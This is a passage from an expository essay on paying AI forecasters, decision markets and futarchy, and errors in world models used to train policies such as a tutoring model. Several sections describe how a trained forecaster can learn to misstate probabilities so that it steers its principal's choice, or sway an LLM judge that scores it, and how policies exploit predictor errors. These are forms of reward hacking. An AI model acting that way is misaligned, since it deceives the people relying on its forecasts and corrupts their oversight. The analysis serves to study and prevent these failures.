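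Conditional forecasts remove the contradiction, because "90% without extra care, 20% with it" can be true whatever the hospital does. Once the action is fixed, the forecast doesn't change the outcome. But the hospital will use the two numbers to choose the action, so the forecaster can still influence that choice. If the forecaster claims that the risk with extra care is above 90%, the hospital withholds the care, and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.09 instead of the 0.16 expected from honesty.

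Vague descriptions of the actions are also a problem, because "extra care" could cover several treatments and the forecast may affect which one the staff choose. Hudson suggests asking about broad groups of actions, then splitting the preferred group in half until one precise action remains. This takes about ten comparisons for 1,000 actions, and joint scoring keeps forecasters honest at each step.

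Conditioning a forecast on the principal's action also doesn't prevent the forecast from influencing other people. Whichever reply the tutor gives, a low forecast could discourage the student or prompt a teacher to help. The university could reduce this effect by withholding individual forecasts from students and teachers, but then it couldn't use those forecasts to offer help.

### When the payment is a training reward

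A human expert can read the payment scheme in advance and work out how to profit from it, but a model may learn the same behaviour without planning to. Suppose a forecaster is trained by reinforcement learning while its forecasts determine the tutor's actions. Occasionally, by chance, it gives A a forecast of 0.05. The tutor then takes B, the forecaster gets a better score than usual, and training makes such forecasts more common.

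Training only on past cases doesn't reward a model for steering decisions, because its forecasts had no influence on those cases. Hudson lists several ways this behaviour could still appear. For example, a model might learn to search for the forecast with the highest expected score, and keep doing so once its forecasts affect decisions. Developers might also keep whichever of several models scores best in use, which favours those that steer decisions towards predictable results.

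An honest mistake can have the same effect as a lie. If the forecaster wrongly gives A a 0.05 chance, the tutor never takes A, so there is no result to correct the error. Overestimates tend to get corrected, because the tutor acts on them and the results are worse than forecast. If a developer retrains the forecaster only on what the tutor chose to do, the forecaster can therefore become accurate about the actions the tutor already takes but remain far too pessimistic about better ones.

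Random choice corrects both problems, but only if the rare actions occur during training. A human expert may be honest because of a 0.1% chance that the principal takes B. A model learns nothing from that chance until it happens, and with 1,000 students there is a 37% probability that it never does. When it does happen, the forecaster's reward is multiplied by 1,000, which can cause a large and erratic update. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used these scaled rewards to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. Their problems were far simpler than tutoring a student. However, software is more reliable than a manager at following through on a random choice, and it can record the exact probabilities.

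Joint scoring fits easily into GRPO, the training method described earlier, which already subtracts the group's average score from each forecast's score. The result is Hudson's zero-sum score, apart from a constant factor, provided that the developer scores the whole group on the same action and outcome. If each forecast instead determined its own action in a simulation, forecasts that led to predictable actions would beat the average, and joint scoring would no longer protect against rewarding them for influencing the choice of action.

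Training a policy requires more from forecasts than making one good choice does, because the developer wants a reward for every candidate reply, including those that no student sees. Joint scoring alone doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for those replies. Hudson proposes choosing at random among only the acceptable actions. The forecasters then have a strict incentive to be honest about each of these, and the principal never has to take an action that looks disastrous. A tutor, for example, could vary between several reasonable explanations but would never give a student false information just to test a forecast.

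A late outcome adds another temptation, which is to have a language model judge the result early. If the judge reads the forecaster's report, a persuasive report can influence its own score. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, argues that advice should be free to affect the decision but not the "answer key" used to pay the adviser. Honesty is sure to remain the best strategy if

γ > D + 2Lε.

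Here γ is how much more an honest report earns than a false one when the judging is independent. D is the adviser's own stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) addresses this issue. L is how much the payment depends on the judge's verdict, and ε is how far the report can shift that verdict.

For a Brier score, L is at most 1, and misstating a probability by x worsens the expected score by x². If a report can shift the judge's probabilities by two percentage points and D is zero, the right-hand side is 0.04. In the worst case, a forecaster could then profit from misstating a probability by almost 20 points. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's stake in the decision, but they don't help when the report influences the judge, because γ and L grow together. The safest judge for a trained forecaster is therefore one that never sees its forecasts,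 as in the news-based training by Turtel and colleagues.

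## When a market price misstates the effect of an action

A decision market can mislead the principal even if every trader bets honestly. This matters most for futarchy, a form of government that Hanson developed from a 1999 article on decision markets. Voters choose a measure of success, such as national welfare. Traders bet on that measure under each proposed policy, and the government adopts the policy under which the measure's price is highest. A company could do the same with its share price. In his 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, Hanson lists dismissing a chief executive as one possible use and names "decision selection bias" as a problem.

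### What a decision reveals

Suppose a board runs a decision market on next year's share price, with one market price if it dismisses the chief executive and another if it doesn't. The first market price estimates P(Y | A), the outcome Y in cases where the board takes action A. But the board needs P(Y | do(A)), the outcome if it takes A whatever else is true. The two differ when the decision is evidence about something else that affects the share price.

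The blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), gives the example of a new owner who may hate the executive enough to ruin the company out of spite. With some invented numbers:

| Owner | Probability | Chance of dismissal | Share price if the executive stays | Share price if the executive goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80% | 10% | $100 | $105 |
| Spiteful | 20% | 100% | $60 | $65 |

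Dismissing the executive adds $5 under either owner. But 71% of dismissals happen under the spiteful owner, so the fair price conditional on dismissal is about $76. The executive keeps the job only under the friendly owner, so the fair price conditional on retention is $100. Comparing these prices makes dismissal look like a $24 loss, and a trader who moved them to reflect the $5 gain would lose money.

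A market price can misstate an action's effect even when no trader has secret information. Anders_H (2015), in *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, imagines traders betting before the 2016 US election on whether North Korea will launch a nuclear attack. There are seven equally likely scenarios. In two of them North Korea would attack whoever won, so the risk is 2/7 under either candidate. But Hillary Clinton wins in three scenarios, one of which includes an attack, and Jeb Bush wins in four, one of which includes an attack. The market prices would therefore imply a risk of 1/3 under Clinton and 1/4 under Bush, even though every trader knows that the election doesn't affect the risk.

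### Letting the prices decide

Anders_H's remedy is for the government to commit in advance to following the prices alone. The decision then can't reveal what a leader privately knows, but it can still reveal what other traders know. Dynomight illustrates this problem with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that side is heads. The organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pays $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin.

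Coin A is slightly better, but traders should pay far more for coin B if they expect to learn before trading ends whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, its price will rise, the organizer will flip it, and the traders will collect $1. Otherwise, its price will collapse and they will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market and revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders bid B's price far above A's, as Dynomight had predicted. But by the close, the prices reflected what each coin would do.

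Hanson's 2025 post accepts that the early price was wrong and blames the order of events: traders set a price, then information arrives, then someone decides. Suppose the organizer flips the wrong coin a share α of the time after the reveal. The fair early price of B is then

0.59(1 − α) / [0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α],

which is 96 cents if α is 5%, and the correct 59 cents only if α is 50%, when the choice is random.

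Dynomight also described a version in which the bias lasts until the market closes. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that the organizer reveals coin B, so half the time the market closes before the reveal. This makes coin B worth at least 0.59/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59), or about 74 cents, so if the market closes first, the organizer flips the worse coin.

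This second version also shows that prices can rank actions badly wrong, which undermines a popular defence of futarchy. According to that defence, prices need only rank the actions correctly, and traders overpay only for actions that the principal probably won't take. As an overpriced action becomes more likely to be chosen, buyers risk being stuck with a bad bet, so they should sell. This reasoning works if traders know that no more information will arrive before the decision, but it can fail when the market closes at an unpredictable time. A trick coin with only a 45% chance of always landing heads would then still be worth at least 62 cents, so the organizer could flip it instead of a coin with a 60% chance of heads.

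Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs if low prices always cancel the bets. Suppose two traders both see a 50% chance that a contract will close above the cancellation price, and both think the action would have a 70% chance of success if it does. If the contract closes below that price, one puts the chance of success at 10% and the other at 40%. Their overall estimates are 40% and 55%, but they disagree only about the case in which they get their money back, so any payout formula gives them the same incentive to bid. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that the principal will choose the wrong action, and it doesn't apply if the principal sometimes takes actions with low prices.

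### Three remedies

**Equal information.** Hanson's first remedy is to let people who know what the decision-maker knows trade in the market. If these insiders' bets reveal that the owner is spiteful, the prices move to $65 with dismissal and $60 without it, showing the $5 benefit of dismissal. This works only if the insiders trade on everything relevant that they know. The alternative is to open a separate market for each combination of hidden factors, but ten yes-or-no factors would require 1,024 markets per action.

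**Immediate decisions.** The principal can also announce the time of the decision shortly beforehand and decide as soon as trading ends, so that no information arrives in between. If the right time is uncertain, Hanson suggests adding "wait" as an option at each step. With Bailey's coins, waiting for the reveal gives a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 84% chance of heads, so "wait" should have the highest price. This works well for the coin examples, but it requires using only the last prices. Many crypto projects instead average prices over several days, including prices set before the latest information arrived.

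A proposer can exploit this. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* (2026) gives the example of a $600,000 marketing campaign that is worth $1.2 million if an exchange joins in and $100,000 if it doesn't. With a 20% chance that the exchange joins, the campaign loses $280,000 on average. But if traders might learn during trading whether the exchange will join, they give extra weight to the case where it does, because news that it won't would probably get the proposal rejected and cancel their bets.

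**Random choice.** Dynomight's version uses a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the principal refunds all bets and takes whichever action seems best, using the prices as a guide. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin flip chooses between the two actions. Traders therefore have to predict the outcome of a randomized trial, in which the choice of action reveals nothing about other conditions that affect the outcome.

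The principal takes the worse action by coin flip only 2.5% of the time, which leaves traders little reason to correct small errors in the price of that action's contract. Suppose the contract sells for 60 cents and is really worth 65. Buying it would normally bring an expected profit of about 8%. If the bet stands only 2.5% of the time, the expected profit falls to 0.2%, and for an outcome a year away the trader could earn more from a savings account. To strengthen the incentive, the principal can multiply the payouts, as in the repair described earlier, or run many markets and let traders use the same money in all of them, since few will ever settle.

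### Traders who care about the decision

A trader may also have a stake in the decision itself. A supplier bidding for a contract, for example, wants to be chosen, and refunds make it cheaper to influence that choice through the market. If the supplier drives down the price of bets on a rival and the principal then rejects the rival, the principal cancels those trades, so the supplier loses nothing on them.

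Random choice can make this problem worse. Suppose a supplier would gain $100,000 if the decision followed the prices, which happens 95% of the time, and its bets stand only 2.5% of the time. Its expected gain would be $95,000. It could therefore afford to make bets that would lose $3.8 million if they stood, because the expected loss would also be $95,000. Multiplying the payouts by 40 would remove this advantage.

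*Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* (Chen, Gao and colleagues) studies an ordinary prediction market in which the first of two traders benefits from a high final price. The example is a drug company that wants a health agency to expect a bad flu season and buy more vaccine. If everyone knows about this interest, the market can still reveal all the company's information, because a company with strong evidence can prove it by making a costly bet.

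Suppose strong evidence puts the chance of a bad season at 70%, weak evidence puts it at 30%, and the company gains 0.5 if others believe its evidence is strong. Under a logarithmic score, a company with weak evidence loses 0.34 on average by claiming 70%, so it gains overall if the lie is believed. By claiming 90%, it would lose 1.03 on average, more than the 0.5 it could gain. A company with strong evidence would lose only 0.15 by claiming 90%. The second trader can therefore conclude that a company claiming 90% has strong evidence, and move the price back to 70%.

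The same market can also settle into a pattern where the company acts identically whatever it knows, so some of its information is lost. If other traders aren't sure whether the company has an interest, and that interest would be large, the market can't reveal everything the company knows.

Experiments have mostly found that manipulation has modest effects. Chen, Gao and colleagues describe a laboratory market in which half the traders earned more if prices were higher. These traders tried to raise prices, but the others knew that manipulators were present and accepted lower prices, so accuracy didn't suffer. In the 1999 Berlin state election, a party emailed its members asking them to buy its contracts, and the price moved only temporarily. Neither market refunded bets depending on which decision was made.

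Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) tested refunds directly in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*. Participants knew how many black balls were in each of two urns and traded on the chance of drawing a black ball from each. In one treatment, a computer drew from the urn with the higher price and cancelled the other market. Participants had no stake in which urn was chosen beyond their trading profits, but they could sometimes increase those profits by misrepresenting which urn had more black balls. When each participant traded alone, the worse urn ended with the higher price in 21.8% of rounds under this rule, compared with 17.4% when the computer drew from both urns.

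Teschner and colleagues found no significant manipulation when a second trader was present, but their data are too thin to support their conclusion that it had disappeared. In rounds where traders could gain by lying, the estimated increase in wrong rankings was 0.18 on a log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.29. The estimate for lone traders was 0.43, which is well within that margin of error. A second trader may well reduce manipulation, but these results are consistent with it either vanishing or staying the same.

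### Markets that control real money

The largest real tests of decision markets come from crypto projects, whose members often govern them by trading or voting with tokens. In October 2026, Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom* counted 22 such projects with $50.5 million controlled by decision markets. Trading has often been light. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* reported in early 2025 that the main platform, MetaDAO, had handled $2.26 million in trades since May 2024, averaging about $219 each.

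MetaDAO has resisted at least one expensive attempt at manipulation. Ben Hawkins wanted to buy $50,000 of its tokens below the market price, and spent $250,000 trying to get a proposal for the purchase passed, according to the founder's account in Solana Compass' *The Rise of MetaDAO*. Other traders bet against him and the proposal failed. Hawkins probably lost much less than $250,000, because he made many of these trades in the "pass" market, which normally refunds traders if the proposal fails. Hawkins and 0xNallok's *Proposal 8* offered to buy up to 500 tokens at $200 or the average price in the "pass" market, whichever was higher, so pushing up that price would also make the purchase more expensive.

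In October 2025, MetaDAO's traders also rejected a $6 million token sale to two investment firms at a discount of about 30%, as The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal* reports. These results are encouraging, but it is much easier to recognize a discount as a loss for existing holders than to judge whether a marketing campaign will work.

Optimism, another crypto project, ran a test of that harder kind in 2025. Traders using play money chose, as a group, five of 22 applicants for grants of 100,000 OP, the project's token, and a council of reviewers chose five from the same 22. The grants were meant to increase the value of assets deposited in applications on Optimism's network. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that the traders' picks gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of the difference came from one project, which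 the council had ranked sixth, one point short of selection.

The prices themselves were far off. Traders predicted that their five picks would gain about $239 million in total, but they gained only around $31 million. Their first choice, with a predicted gain of $59 million, gained nothing. Optimism suggests several causes, including the lack of real losses, a misleading starting price and strategic trading to influence the grants. Selection may also have contributed, but the test can't separate its effect from theirs.

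It's also unclear whether the grants caused any of the growth. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* found that the projects' earlier growth seemed to explain their later growth. A critic quoted in Optimism's *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* says that most of the gain came from changes in asset prices. Traders could therefore have picked successful projects without knowing what effect a grant would have.

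### The case for a gatekeeper

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* argues that open markets can't protect a crypto project from people who write proposals to enrich themselves. In its examples, a proposal passes if the token's price in the "pass" market is at least 2% above its price in the "fail" market. Suppose someone asks for $1 million for useless consulting, which would reduce the token's value from $1.00 to $0.98. To get the proposal passed, they have to keep buying tokens in the "pass" market at $1.02, four cents more than the tokens would be worth. If other traders sell them 10 million tokens, the proposer overpays by $400,000 but still gains $600,000 overall. Traders would have to sell 25 million tokens to stop the proposal, but many holders won't sell because they want to keep their tokens even if it passes.

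A proposer can also make rejection more harmful. In another example, a firm asks for a $500,000 grant for services worth $100,000 and threatens to withdraw its existing support if it doesn't get the money. The threat lowers the "fail" price to $0.965, so the proposal needs only $0.984 to pass, and it does so at its fair price of $0.99. The prices are correct, but comparing them one proposal at a time rewards threats, whereas a known policy of refusing would discourage them.

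The suggested remedy is for reviewers to reject vague, abusive or threatening proposals before trading starts. But the reviewers could then approve harmful proposals of their own and block everyone else's. One reader replied that the danger is mostly theoretical, because holders would expect more thefts after a successful 2% theft and sell at a discount of 5 to 10%. That would make the attack more expensive, and Hawkins's failure gives the reply some support. The dollar amounts in the argument are hypothetical, though, so the outcome depends on how many people will trade against a bad proposal, which probably varies a lot between projects.

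### AI traders and rewards based on prices

AI traders could make thin markets more accurate, since a model can study small proposals that aren't worth a person's time. But their money would still be locked up in bets that rarely settle. Copies of one model share blind spots, so they may all miss the same manipulation. Outsiders may also not know whose interests an AI trader serves, and Chen, Gao and colleagues found that a market can fail to reveal all its traders' information in that case. Fake participants are also easy to create. Optimism removed 4,122 suspected bots from its play-money test and kept 430 forecasters.

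A policy rewarded with market prices can learn to take actions that indicate good outcomes without causing them. Suppose half of a tutor's students are strong, with an 80% chance of passing the exam, and half are weak, with a 40% chance. Hard problems lower everyone's chance by five points, but the tutor gives them to 90% of strong students and only 10% of weak ones. Traders who can't see which students are strong should price a pass at 71% after hard problems and 44% after easy ones. Rewarding the tutor with these prices would teach it to give hard problems to everyone.

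This problem is easier to fix for software than for a company's board. The developer can show traders exactly what the tutor saw, so that they learn nothing new about the student from its choice. If privacy rules this out, the developer can instead use Hudson's random choice among acceptable replies in a small share of conversations, and cancel the bets on the rest.

Refunds cause another problem when the university uses markets to compare whole versions of the tutor. If it refunds bets on any version that fails a pilot, traders will probably overpay for a risky, untested version, as they did for the trick coin. A developer who used those early prices as a reward would be training the tutor to be risky.

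## How an error in the predictor passes into the trained system

A predictor's mistake harms the policy only if it changes what training rewards. An error that is the same for every reply doesn't change how the replies rank, so the harmful errors are those that differ between replies. These errors can build up over a long simulation, lead a search to favour whatever the predictor overrates, or make a bad policy look better than a good one.

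### Small errors over many steps

If a world model is slightly wrong about every step, the simulation lemma limits how wrong it can be about a whole run. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a standard version. Let ε be the one-step error, the most by which the world model misstates the probability of any event in the next step. Let R be the largest reward or penalty in a step, and let γ be the discount factor, which makes each step count slightly less than the one before. For any policy, the real and simulated total rewards differ by at most

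2γεR/(1 − γ)².

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps whose rewards matter. It appears twice because, with a longer horizon, the model can make errors at more steps and each error can affect more reward.

Suppose the one-step error is 1% and R is 1. With γ = 0.9, about ten steps count, the bound is 1.8, and the best possible total is 10. With γ = 0.99, about a hundred steps count and the bound is 198. Totals can only range from −100 to 100, a span of 200, so a bound of 198 rules out almost nothing.

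Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found that the usual proof overcounts. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of probability at every step, which adds up to an impossible 200% after 200 steps. In fact, only the part that is still right can go wrong, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of the probability is still right after t steps, or 13% after 200. For rewards between 0 and 1, this gives a bound of

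1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

| Bound for a 1% one-step error, rewards from 0 to 1 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible total | 10 | 100 |
| Usual simulation lemma | 0.9 | 99 |
| Lobel and Parr | 0.83 | 49.7 |

Nobody can improve on this bound without further assumptions, because some cases reach it. Suppose a student earns a reward of 1 for every week of study and never stops, but the world model gives the student a 1% chance of quitting for good each week. With γ = 0.99, the real total is 100 and the simulated total is 50.3.

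These figures apply to a fixed policy. If a developer trains the policy in the world model, the possible loss doubles, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best policy and too high for the one training selects. With γ = 0.99, the loss could then be 99.5 out of 100.

### Why the training loss may matter more

In *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang (2024) doubts that the accumulation of one-step errors explains most of the trouble seen in practice. The error in evaluating a policy, as a share of the largest possible total reward, grows only in proportion to the horizon. Error grows at least that fast in almost every method that learns from single steps, including many that use no world model. Jiang suspects that the problem is the one-step error itself, because the lemma behind this result assumes accurate probabilities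 and many developers train their models for something else.

World models are commonly trained to predict a single next state, with a penalty for the squared distance from the real one. Suppose a student is equally likely to practise and score 90 on next week's quiz, or not to practise and score 10. The squared penalty is lowest for a prediction of 50, the average of the two scores. Because no such student scores 50, the one-step error in the lemma's sense is 100%. The simulation then starts the following week from this impossible score.

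The squared penalty can still work if small differences between states make little difference to later rewards, as in many machine-control problems. Otherwise, the developer can use maximum likelihood, which trains the model to give a high probability to what actually happened next. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) proves error bounds for models trained this way that hardly depend on the horizon, although the best policy in such a model can still be too hard to compute. Developers already train language models to predict text by maximum likelihood, which gives text-based world models a good start. Training a simulator further on a judge's scores, as the Qwen team did, removes some of the assurance these bounds provide.

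Jiang shows that grading a world model only on the rewards it predicts can favour a false model. Suppose half of all students learn only from explanations and half only from practice problems. An accurate simulator draws a student of one type at random, which often doesn't match the real student, so its average squared error is 0.5. A false simulator, in which every student has an even chance of learning from either method, has an error of only 0.25. The false simulator scores better, but a tutor trained in it would gain nothing from finding out which type a student is.

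Even a predictor trained well on single steps can make larger errors under the trained policy than on the data, because the policy may choose different actions. Suppose the average one-step error in the university's records is 0.1%, but all of it comes from a kind of hint that makes up 1% of the replies. The error on those hints is then 10%. If the trained tutor uses them in half of its replies, its average one-step error is 5%, fifty times what the developer measured.

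### Choosing what the predictor overrates

If the predictor overrates such hints, training moves the tutor towards them. This happens to some extent even if the predictor is right on average. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate replies and picks the one with the highest predicted value. The replies' true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The prediction errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true values.

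Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard formula for this situation:

true value of the winner = reliability × spread of the predictions × expected maximum.

Reliability is the share of the variation in predictions that reflects real differences. Here it is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5. The predictions have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The reply with the highest prediction therefore has an average predicted value of 1.41 × 2.51 = 3.5. Its true value averages half of that, 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the best reply in the group.

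| Candidates | Winner's predicted value | Winner's true value | True value of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

In this case, searching more candidates still finds better replies, but it also widens the gap between the winner's predicted value and its true value. Improving the predictor is often a better use of effort. With 100 candidates, halving the predictor's errors would raise the winner's true value to 2.2, nearly as much as searching 1,000 candidates would.

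Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. The final score overstated accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Their formula predicted the average first-round overstatement well (9.0 points with 16 questions, against 9.1 observed), but it was several points off for individual models and tasks.

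The formula assumes equally large errors for all candidates, which is usually too optimistic. In *WingBench* (2026), a benchmark where AI agents search for better wing designs, the predictor's errors are largest far from its training data, which is where the search goes. Suppose two replies both have a predicted value of 2. One is a familiar explanation with an error SD of 0.5, so its expected true value is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The other is a new kind of hint with an error SD of 2, so its expected true value is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the reward is the raw prediction, both replies receive the same reward, and training does not favor the explanation.

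The usual measures of accuracy can miss this problem. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove that a predictor can explain almost all the variation in outcomes and still rank the worst candidate first. They also show that checking random cases can be misleading. If the predictor badly overrates 1% of replies, a random check finds it 99% reliable. But a group of 100 replies has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated reply, which the predictor may well rank first. Ma and Zhao therefore recommend checking the replies the predictor ranks first. Across 432 fitted predictors, the results of such checks closely tracked how well the predictors' choices turned out, while the usual accuracy measure sometimes tracked this only weakly.

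### Rare errors of enormous size

A wider search has brought some real gain in every case so far, but it can make the result worse if the predictor occasionally makes a huge mistake. Suppose a fault adds 20 to the prediction for one reply in 1,000, regardless of the reply's quality. With 100 candidates, the fault lowers the winner's average true value only from 1.8 to 1.6, because most groups of that size contain no affected reply. With 1,000 candidates, it lowers the average from 2.3 to about 1.0, which is worse than the result with 100.

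If every fault had the same size, a much wider search would eventually choose the best reply among the faulty ones. With heavy-tailed errors, there is always a larger fault to find. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, as with the sizes of cities or financial losses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the predicted value as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is an independent error. They study what happens to the average of V when a developer accepts only replies with U above a threshold t:

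- If X has a sufficiently heavy tail compared with V, then as t rises, the average of V returns to what it was with no selection at all.
- If the tail of X is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average of V grows without limit.

In the heavy-tailed case, a very high prediction almost always means a very large error, and so says nothing about quality.

The evidence on current reward models is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two reward models and found mostly light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would score too highly, but found that extremely improbable text raised the score only slightly. Both models are small and old, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. The favourable result also requires errors to be independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice.

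A predicted probability can't be heavy-tailed, because it can't exceed 1. A developer who uses the student's predicted chance of passing the exam as the tutor's reward therefore avoids the extreme case. But a reply with a predicted chance of 95% and a real chance of 50% can still score higher than every other reply.

### When a world model reverses a ranking

Bhamidipaty and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, ask whether a developer could at least find a world model that never prefers the worse of two policies. They call a world model exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

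real value of π > real value of π′, but simulated value of π′ > simulated value of π.

Their main theorem is that this is almost unavoidable whenever the developer can adjust the policy's probabilities slightly in every direction, as in ordinary training. The only exceptions are world models that rank all policies in exactly the order of their real values and those that give every policy the same value.

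A world model can correctly predict that two changes each help, yet wrongly predict the effect of trading one for the other. Suppose each extra minute of explanation really raises a student's chance of passing by 3 points, and each extra minute of practice raises it by 1 point, but the world model puts both gains at 2 points. If the tutor replaces two minutes of explanation with three minutes of practice, the world model predicts a change of −4 + 6 = +2 points, while the real change is −6 + 3 = −3. A trade like this exists unless the direction of fastest improvement is the same in reality and in the world model. If the direction is the same throughout even a small region of policies, the mathematical form of these value functions implies that the ranking of all policies is the same too. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent the error, because the same trades exist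 among them.

Reward hacking is the corresponding problem with a wrong reward, where two reward functions rank policies differently in the same world. In model exploitation, the reward stays the same and the ranking differs between two versions of the world. Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that any case of exploitation can be recast as reward hacking, but not every case of reward hacking can be recast as exploitation. If the developer has only a short list of policies, then for almost any such list some imperfect but useful reward never reverses a ranking, while no similar guarantee exists for world models. However, the counterexample behind this last result is a task so simple that every possible world model ranks its three policies correctly, so no exploitation can occur in it.

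Small reversals may not matter, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues also calculate a safe horizon. Let τ be the largest reversal the developer will tolerate, and let ε again be the one-step error. With rewards between 0 and 1, no two policies can be reversed by more than τ, both in reality and in the simulation, as long as the effective horizon is at most

H = [(1 + τ) + √((1 − τ)² + 4τ/ε)]/2.

With τ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. To plan safely over 52 weekly steps with the same tolerance, the one-step error would have to be below 0.04%. As a rough rule, the horizon should stay below √(τ/ε), so a horizon ten times as long needs an error a hundred times smaller.

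### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the reversal will be large. In four small examples, Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared the largest real reversal with the limit given by their formula. The largest real reversal was 4.35 against a limit of 8.52 in the worst case, 0.66 against 8.79 in another, and zero in the other two. A policy can also improve greatly in a world model that misjudges some of the choices along the way.

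In *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, Ariq and Ahmad (2026) tested how often a learned world model ranks policies correctly despite its errors. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated bodies, one running and one walking. The model ordered about 98% of pairs correctly for running and 90% for walking, partly because errors shared by two policies cancel when the model compares them.

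Further training weakened this agreement. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies in each task for 500 more steps inside the unchanged world model, which reversed the ranking 30% of the time for running and 20% for walking. Average real performance fell in both tasks. The simulated scores also fell on average, though by less, so the policies weren't just collecting inflated rewards. In one case, real performance dropped from 329 to 150 while the simulated score went from 372 to 373. The percentages are rough because each task had only ten policies, but they show that a good ranking of existing policies doesn't guarantee a good ranking after more training.

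A world model's training data affect which policies it scores inaccurately. *GroundedDream* (2026) found that two robot world models overstated success most for the weakest policies. One likely cause is training mainly on successful demonstrations, which gives a model few examples of failure. A predictor trained on a university's records from only its best tutors could overrate weak tutoring for the same reason.

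Robots can still gain from training in imperfect world models, as software agents did. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), policies trained this way beat their starting policy in every configuration. In the best case, success at ringing a bell rose from 44% to 75%. On a real robot, progress on a lifting task rose from 10% to 25% or 30%, depending on the world model. Training in the original simulator still worked better than training in a world model.

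### Shorter simulated runs

The simplest defence against accumulated error is to end simulated runs early. If the predictor misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, at most 5% is misplaced after five steps. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason some methods keep simulated runs below about ten steps.

Training on short simulated runs requires an estimate of all the reward still to come after the last step, and that estimate can be badly wrong. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that some states appear only at the end of a run. The policy never acts from these states, so training never corrects their estimated values, but it still uses them to update the values of earlier states. If one of these estimates is too high, the policy learns to seek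 out that state, and the error spreads to the earlier values. When Sims and colleagues replaced the learned world model with a perfect one and kept the runs short, existing methods failed on most tasks. One remedy is to use deliberately low estimates of later reward.

This is a warning for the plan to simulate one week with the tutor and let a forecaster predict the rest of the year. The forecaster learns from real exam results, so its values shouldn't spiral upwards in the same way. But if the tutor's new hints leave students in a state that no former student was in, the records contain no results that could correct the forecast for that state.

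### Penalizing disagreement

Developers can also train several world models on the same data, each from a different random start. This group is called an ensemble. Its members tend to agree where they have plenty of data and disagree elsewhere, so the developer subtracts a penalty:

reward = average prediction − λ × standard deviation of the predictions.

Suppose five models give a familiar explanation chances of success of 69%, 70%, 71%, 72% and 73%, and give a new hint chances of 55%, 60%, 85%, 90% and 95%. The hint has the higher average, 77% against 71%. But if the score is the average minus λ times the standard deviation, then with λ = 1 the explanation scores 0.70 and the hint 0.61.

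The penalty can't detect a mistake that all the models share, such as predicting a higher exam score whenever quiz scores rise.

Penalizing new actions discourages good ones along with bad ones. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two slot machines. The data show that one pays out half the time and contain nothing about the other. With a large enough penalty, the policy always plays the first machine, even if the second pays out far more often.

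One alternative is to stop penalizing disagreement and use it only to decide when to end a simulated run. Runs then typically lasted 64 to 512 steps, so they depended less on the final estimate. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 95% after five steps but only 8% after 256. Across 33 datasets, the method performed about as well as leading pessimistic methods and set new records on seven.

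However, their policy learns which machine is better by briefly trying the unknown one and observing the result. A tutor whose results arrive a year later can't do this within a conversation, so it would lose much of the benefit of experimenting but still have the downsides.

### Staying close to a known policy

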